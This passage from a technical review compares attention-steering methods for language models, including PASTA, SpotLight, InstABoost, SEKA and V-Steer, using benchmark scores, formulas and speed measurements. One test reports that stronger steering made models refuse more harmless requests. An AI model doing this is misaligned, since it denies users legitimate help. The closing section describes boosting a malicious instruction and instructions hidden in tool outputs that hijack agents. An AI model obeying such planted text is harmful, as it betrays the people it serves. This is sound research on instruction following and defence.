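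These tests are still commonly used. *PRISM-Δ* (2026), which introduces another steering method, also uses CounterFact, BiasBios and the pronoun task. However, their prompts are all short, and PASTA did worse in a test with longer prompts by Li and colleagues. Each prompt contained 30 passages followed by a question, and only one passage held the answer. Models tend to miss the answer when it is in the middle, so the researchers applied PASTA either to the middle passages, roughly the fifth to the twenty-fifth, or to all 30. Either way, Qwen3 models of all three sizes generally answered fewer questions correctly than without steering.

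Marking so much text may explain part of this failure. About 20 irrelevant passages gained attention along with the right one. Marking all 30 passages left mainly the question unmarked, so PASTA reduced the model's attention to it. The test does not show what would happen if a user marked only the passage with the answer.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested something closer to that case with HotpotQA, in which each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. They marked the facts that support the answer. Across seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, PASTA changed the share of exactly correct answers by −2 to +3 percentage points.

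They found equally small effects on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction changed by at most 3 percentage points in either direction. It rose from 49% to 52% on Qwen2.5 72B, stayed at 45% on Llama 3.1 70B, and fell from 35% to 32% on Mistral 7B. Both research teams used PASTA as a baseline for their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it than its inventors did. Even so, the large gains from 2023 did not carry over to general instruction following on these models.

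### Asterisks and capital letters

Plain-text emphasis is the obvious thing to try before PASTA because it needs no access to a model's attention. In the original experiments, its effect depended on which text was marked. Asterisks around the instruction cut LLaMA-7B's share of valid JSON outputs from 60.00% to 18.55%, and quotation marks cut it to 4.56%. Both slightly raised accuracy on BiasBios when placed around the first sentence of a biography. A mark at the end of an instruction comes just before the answer, which may have disrupted the output of a base model trained only to continue text.

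Newer models respond better to double asterisks. In the 2026 retest, the asterisks raised 14 of the 15 scores in the table above, by between 0.1 and 17.2 points. The exception was Gemma 3 4B's pronoun score, which fell from 41.34 to 38.86. On the pronoun task, the asterisks did about as well as PASTA with the two smaller Qwen models and much better with Gemma 3 12B. On CounterFact, they did worse than PASTA.

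Recent models have also learned something about what emphasis means. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differed only in which word was emphasized, using markers such as capital letters, bold, italics and underlining. In the answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", for instance, the emphasis belongs on "senator", not "book".

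Every model gave the better sentence the higher probability more often than chance, even when Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols. When asked to choose between the two sentences, the best model, Gemma 4 31B, was right 95.3% of the time. The PASTA paper's view that models can't interpret emphasis in plain text is therefore out of date, although judging where emphasis belongs is a different skill from following an emphasized instruction.

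*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the formatting of whole prompts rather than emphasis on one part. It compared Markdown with plain text in prompts containing 10 to 160 instructions. None of the five models followed instructions consistently and meaningfully better with Markdown, and one Qwen model usually did slightly worse.

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues changed only the case of letters in benchmark questions and measured attention and accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writing the words that contained the answer in capitals and everything else in lowercase raised the share of attention on those words by about two percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating capitals and lowercase letters within the words drew even more attention but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the loss reached almost 14 points.

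This is direct evidence that more attention to the right words does not always produce a better answer. The gains from capitals need the same caution as those on BiasBios and CounterFact, because the researchers capitalized text they knew contained the answer, which can give away the right option in a multiple-choice question. Dillitzer and colleagues found that capitals had almost no effect on the two text-only models that reason at length before answering. These models' accuracy typically changed by less than half a point, whichever letters were capitalized.

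## How PASTA compares with other ways to steer a model

Several other methods change a model's internal calculations while it runs. Some edit the hidden states that carry information between layers, while others edit the attention logits, the keys, the values, or the model's output. What a method edits affects what it can do, how much preparation it needs, and how fast it runs.

### Activation steering pushes towards a trait

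Activation steering adds a vector *v* to the hidden state *h*, the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer:

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The number *c* sets the strength. Researchers often obtain *v* by comparing the model's hidden states on examples that show a trait, such as sadness, with those on examples that don't.

The vector does not refer to any part of the prompt, so a sadness vector pushes every answer towards sadness, whatever the user wrote. PASTA can only strengthen a request for sadness that the prompt already contains. Activation steering therefore suits a general trait that is easier to show with examples than to describe, while PASTA is the better fit when the relevant fact or instruction is already in the prompt. Venkateswaran and Contractor note that activation steering needs contrasting examples for each behavior, and that combining vectors for several instructions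 is not straightforward.

Too much activation steering can also degrade the text. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* steered a model with a sadness vector while asking it to define art. At a strength of 0.4, the answer was readable and on topic, but at 0.6 it became repeated phrases about loss and grief.

### SpotLight and InstABoost change attention logits

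Attention steering is older than PASTA. Ji and colleagues published *Controlling the focus of pretrained language generation models* in 2022, and Venkateswaran and Contractor cite it as earlier work on steering attention. Their own method, SpotLight, sets a minimum share of attention for the marked span. If the marked tokens hold a share *p* at some position and the target is *t*, SpotLight adds a bonus to their logits whenever *p* is below *t*:

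$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log\frac{t}{p} \quad \text{for marked tokens}, \qquad p' = \frac{t}{1 + t - p}$$

If the target is 0.10 and a head puts 0.02 of its attention on the instruction, the method multiplies the instruction's weight by five. After renormalization, the instruction's share is about 0.093, slightly below the target. The method doesn't change heads that already put 0.10 or more of their attention on the instruction.

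*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* introduces InstABoost, which adds the same constant *B* to the marked logits in every head. This multiplies the ratio of marked to unmarked attention by *M* = *eᴮ*, which the researchers tuned between 1 and 20. PASTA at alpha = 0.01 multiplies that ratio by 100, so InstABoost with *M* = 100, restricted to PASTA's heads, would have the same formula as PASTA.

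The table shows the marked share that each rule produces in one steered head.

| Marked share before steering | PASTA, alpha = 0.01 | InstABoost, *M* = 20 | InstABoost, *M* = 5 | SpotLight, target 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

SpotLight strongly affects heads that give the marked text almost no attention, but it never raises the marked text's share of attention above the target. InstABoost barely changes those heads and increases attention most in heads that already give the marked text a moderate share.

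The InstABoost paper supports its rule with a simplified model in which rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the prompt. If *m* instruction rules and *k* competing rules apply, the competing text has to become stronger by a factor of

$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

to override the instruction. With one instruction rule, four competing rules and *M* = 10, the factor is 2.8. The same boost also weakens harmless context that the model needs, so the theory predicts the over-emphasis seen with PASTA. It assumes that attention falls almost entirely on rules that apply, which is much tidier than attention in a real language model.

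SpotLight is useful when instructions change with every request, because it needs no profiling and raises attention to the marked text only when it falls below a target. On IFEval, all seven models followed every instruction in a larger share of prompts with SpotLight than with PASTA, by 3 to 11 percentage points. Venkateswaran and Contractor used a target of 0.10 throughout, without tuning it for each model, but the right target depends on the task. When they raised it in tests of refusing harmful requests, models also refused more harmless ones. For the question about art, a target of 0.4 produced an answer that expressed sadness but never defined art.

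InstABoost is the simplest of these methods to try because it has one number to set and no heads to choose. Even at *M* = 19, the model answered the question about art.

### SEKA edits keys and V-Steer edits values

SEKA, the method that Li and colleagues tested against PASTA in 2026, edits the key vectors of marked tokens before the model computes attention. In simplified form, the edit is

$$k'_j = k_j + g\,P\,k_j$$

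The matrix *P* picks out the part of a key associated with relevance, and *g* sets how much to amplify it. Li and colleagues derive *P* from the same contrast between relevant and irrelevant questions that they use in their quick search for heads. That search also selects the heads that SEKA edits. The full method averages two such corrections.

PASTA gives every marked token in a head the same advantage over unmarked text. SEKA adds *g* times the match between the query and *Pk* to the token's logit, so the change varies by token and can be negative. A variant, AdaSEKA, blends several learned matrices according to the prompt.

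SEKA is a strong candidate for long prompts. In the test with 30 passages, where PASTA generally lowered accuracy, marking the middle passages with SEKA substantially raised accuracy when one of them contained the answer. SEKA needs some preparation, though. Its projections usually stabilized with about 50 synthetic examples, and the user has to tune four settings.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, introduced V-Steer for prompts in which two instructions conflict. It leaves attention weights alone and multiplies the value vectors of the tokens:

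$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, m_j\, v_j$$

By default, the multiplier *m* is 3.5 for the instruction the model should follow, 0.25 for the conflicting one and 1 for everything else. If a head gives the first instruction 0.10 of its attention and the second 0.30, their effective weights become 0.35 and 0.075, and the rest of the prompt keeps its original weight. PASTA would also reduce attention to the rest of the prompt.

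V-Steer chooses heads separately for each prompt. The model reads the prompt once and computes the scores for its first output token. For each head, the software then calculates how much each instruction contributed to the score of the most likely token:

$$\phi_S = \sum_{j \in S} A_j\, r^\top W_O v_j$$

Here *S* is the set of tokens in the instruction, *W*ₒ maps the head's output back into the hidden state, and *r* is the direction in the hidden state that raises the chosen token's score. V-Steer edits the heads in which the lower-priority instruction contributes more. This calculation replaces PASTA's profiling, but it covers only the first token of the answer and leaves out indirect effects through later layers. In one test, heads chosen by a calculation that included those effects worked about equally well.

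### Editing the output, or letting the model mark the text

Selective Prompt Anchoring, which Tian and Zhang published in 2025, adjusts the output logits, the model's scores for each possible next word or word piece. Its main practical advantage is that it doesn't need access to attention weights. In Li and colleagues' tests, it beat PASTA on CounterFact for three of five models, but every model scored lower on BiasBios with it than with the plain prompt. Qwen3-8B's BiasBios score fell from 76.08 to 37.02.

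AutoPASTA, in which the model itself picks the sentence to emphasize, makes sense for answering questions from supplied documents when no person can mark each one. This extra step takes time, and if the model picks the wrong sentence, steering reinforces the mistake.

Tests of V-Steer suggest that its results depend heavily on how the text is found. Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher-priority of two conflicting instructions 83.5% of the time when Zeng and colleagues supplied the exact spans, but 34.2% when they located the spans from attention patterns alone. When they had a language model extract the instructions, given one worked example, the results nearly matched those with the exact spans.

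### Why steering every head can work

Zhang and colleagues found that PASTA did worse when steering all heads than when steering selected ones, yet SpotLight and InstABoost steer every head and often help. This is most likely because PASTA shifts attention much more. At alpha = 0.01, it raises the marked text's share of attention from 0.10 to 0.92. InstABoost would raise the same share to at most 0.69, and SpotLight with a target of 0.10 would leave it unchanged. If every head shifted as far as it does under PASTA, the model could use little information from the rest of the prompt.

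The V-Steer experiments come closest to separating the effect of steering strength from that of head choice. Zeng and colleagues kept the multipliers fixed and changed only which heads they edited in Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy figures below are averages over four kinds of prompt in which a user contradicts a higher-priority instruction. An output counts as broken if it repeats the same five-word sequence more than twice.

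| Heads edited | Followed the higher-priority instruction | Broken outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – |
| Those V-Steer selects | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those V-Steer leaves out | 9.8% | 0.38% |

At this strength, editing every head was as effective as choosing heads carefully. It produced 14 times as many broken outputs, though they were still rare. The multipliers weighted one instruction 14 times as heavily as the other, far less than PASTA's factor of 100. This supports the explanation based on strength, but the experiment edited values and did not repeat the comparison at higher strengths.

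Zeng and colleagues also applied PASTA's reweighting both to all heads and to V-Steer's selected heads. They tuned the strength separately for each set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of head choice. In SEKA's tests with random projections in place of learned ones, removing the head filter cut Qwen3-4B's pronoun score from 90.42 to 41.98 but raised Qwen3-14B's CounterFact score from 86.28 to 95.26.

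None of these studies compared all heads with PASTA's profiled heads at several values of alpha on the same model. A user can run a small version of that test before profiling. Trying an alpha of 0.1 in every head first is reasonable because it multiplies the ratio of marked to unmarked attention by 10, which is within InstABoost's range.

### Scores side by side

The InstABoost paper compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores are the share of answers that met each task's criterion, with 95% confidence intervals.

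| Task type | Plain instruction | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.693 ± 0.05 | 0.823 ± 0.04 | 0.927 ± 0.03 | 0.880 ± 0.04 |
| AI persona | 0.860 ± 0.05 | 0.885 ± 0.04 | 0.790 ± 0.06 | 0.925 ± 0.03 |
| Question answering | 0.625 ± 0.07 | 0.560 ± 0.07 | 0.580 ± 0.07 | 0.625 ± 0.07 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 0.640 ± 0.10 | 0.580 ± 0.09 | 0.580 ± 0.09 | 0.620 ± 0.09 |

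PASTA's gain on emotion tasks is clear. Its lower scores on question answering and toxicity could be due to chance, because the intervals overlap widely. None of the activation steering methods scored higher than the plain instruction on any of these four task types.

The comparison probably understates what PASTA can do. The researchers tuned the strength of SpotLight and InstABoost on validation examples but fixed PASTA's alpha at 0.01 and its *k* at 700, which keeps 68% of the model's 1,024 heads in each task's ranking. If they profiled on four tasks with unrelated rankings, about 224 heads would make the cutoff on all four, well above the 50 to 150 that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

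Li and colleagues also ran SEKA in their retest of PASTA. Two of their five models show how much the gap varies:

| Model and task | Plain prompt | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 39.04 | 92.70 | 99.08 | 99.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, BiasBios | 76.08 | 86.32 | 88.74 | 88.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, pronouns | 98.00 | 98.86 | 98.56 | 99.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CounterFact | 45.34 | 68.30 | 98.86 | 92.48 |
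| Gemma 3 12B, BiasBios | 91.26 | 94.72 | 93.04 | 91.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B, pronouns | 93.92 | 68.47 | 97.70 | 96.88 |

On Qwen3-8B, SEKA has a large lead over PASTA only on CounterFact. On Gemma 3 12B, it leads by about 30 points on both CounterFact and pronouns, but PASTA does slightly better on BiasBios. Li and colleagues were generous to PASTA in taking the best of three head sets, but they also tuned SEKA's four settings separately for each model and task. For Gemma's pronoun task they chose a negative gain, which shrinks the supposedly relevant part of the key. Since each team was testing its own method, small leads are weak evidence of which method is better.

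### Speed and memory

PASTA adds little computation if the model already stores its attention weights in full. In their code repository, Zhang and colleagues claim "no increase in inference time", but most current models run with fused attention kernels, which gain speed by processing attention in small blocks, and existing versions of PASTA lose that speed.

Li and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen3-8B with prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. The memory figures are for ten prompts at once.

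| Method | Seconds per sample | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.63 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.75 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.66 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.22 GB |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | 5.87 | Cannot process prompts in batches |

Memory use grows with the square of the prompt's length. Qwen3-8B has 32 attention heads in each layer, so the table for ten prompts of this length holds about 6 billion weights per layer, which take up about 12 GB at two bytes each.

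Zeng and colleagues found a similar slowdown on Llama-3.1-8B, where attention steering raised the time per output token from 10.3 to 24.7 milliseconds, but peak memory rose by less than 1%. V-Steer took 10.4 milliseconds per token. It changes the stored values once, after the model has read the prompt, and then generates the output with the usual kernel. SpotLight's slowdown was smaller, at 3% to 33% depending on the model and dataset, but Venkateswaran and Contractor ran their baseline without batching or other optimizations.

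PASTA's rule does not require building the full table. Zeng and colleagues argue that attention steering always has to build it, and the versions they timed do. But in its logit form, the rule only adds log(alpha) to certain logits, and a fused kernel could do this as it works through each block. PyTorch's FlexAttention, for example, lets programmers supply a function that modifies each logit inside a fused kernel.

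An ordinary kernel could also work in principle. PASTA's bonus depends only on the head and the token receiving attention, so software could store it as one extra number in each key. The matching number in the query would be 1 in steered heads and 0 in the others. InstABoost could use the same method. SpotLight is harder to adapt because its bonus depends on the share of attention already on the marked text, which has to be calculated first.

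Either approach should remove most of PASTA's extra memory use, since the model would no longer store the table. Nobody in these studies timed PASTA this way, so the remaining slowdown is unknown. For now, SEKA and V-Steer are the safer choices for long prompts or busy services.

### When system and user instructions conflict

Many applications begin with a system message, in which the developer sets rules that should take priority over the user's requests. Models often don't follow this priority. In one benchmark that Zeng and colleagues used, the system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for fewer than five. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 6.8% of the simplest cases, and V-Steer raised this to 83.5%.

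Adding stronger wording, "You must always follow this constraint," to the system message raised compliance from 4.9% to 31.7% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while V-Steer reached 92.0%. PASTA's reweighting reached 58% to 79% across the settings tested, whether it used all heads or those selected by V-Steer. Attention steering could help developers enforce rules that a model can already follow but tends to abandon when a user objects.

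The method strengthens whatever text someone marks and does not determine which instruction deserves priority. In another test, the prompt attributed one instruction to a chief executive and a conflicting one to an intern. When Zeng and colleagues boosted the intern's instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the chief executive's fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. An application that marks a malicious or mistaken instruction therefore makes the model more likely to follow it.

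The software also has to locate the conflict, which was easy in the benchmarks because they supplied the relevant text. Marking whole messages is simpler but can suppress the user's actual task. On a broader benchmark, marking whole messages lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out tasks under conflict from 38.1 to 15.4. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 66.1 to 57.6, though weaker suppression reduced the loss to about two points.

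Instructions hidden in the output of outside tools, such as a web page that an AI agent reads, were even harder to handle. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on that test with and without V-Steer, and 11% when the researchers also added a prompt explaining the order of priority. Even when the system and user messages agreed, V-Steer lowered the model's scores for resisting hijacking and protecting secret information by about eight points each. A developer who uses steering for safety still needs other defenses against untrusted text, and should test the steered model on ordinary requests as well as attacks.
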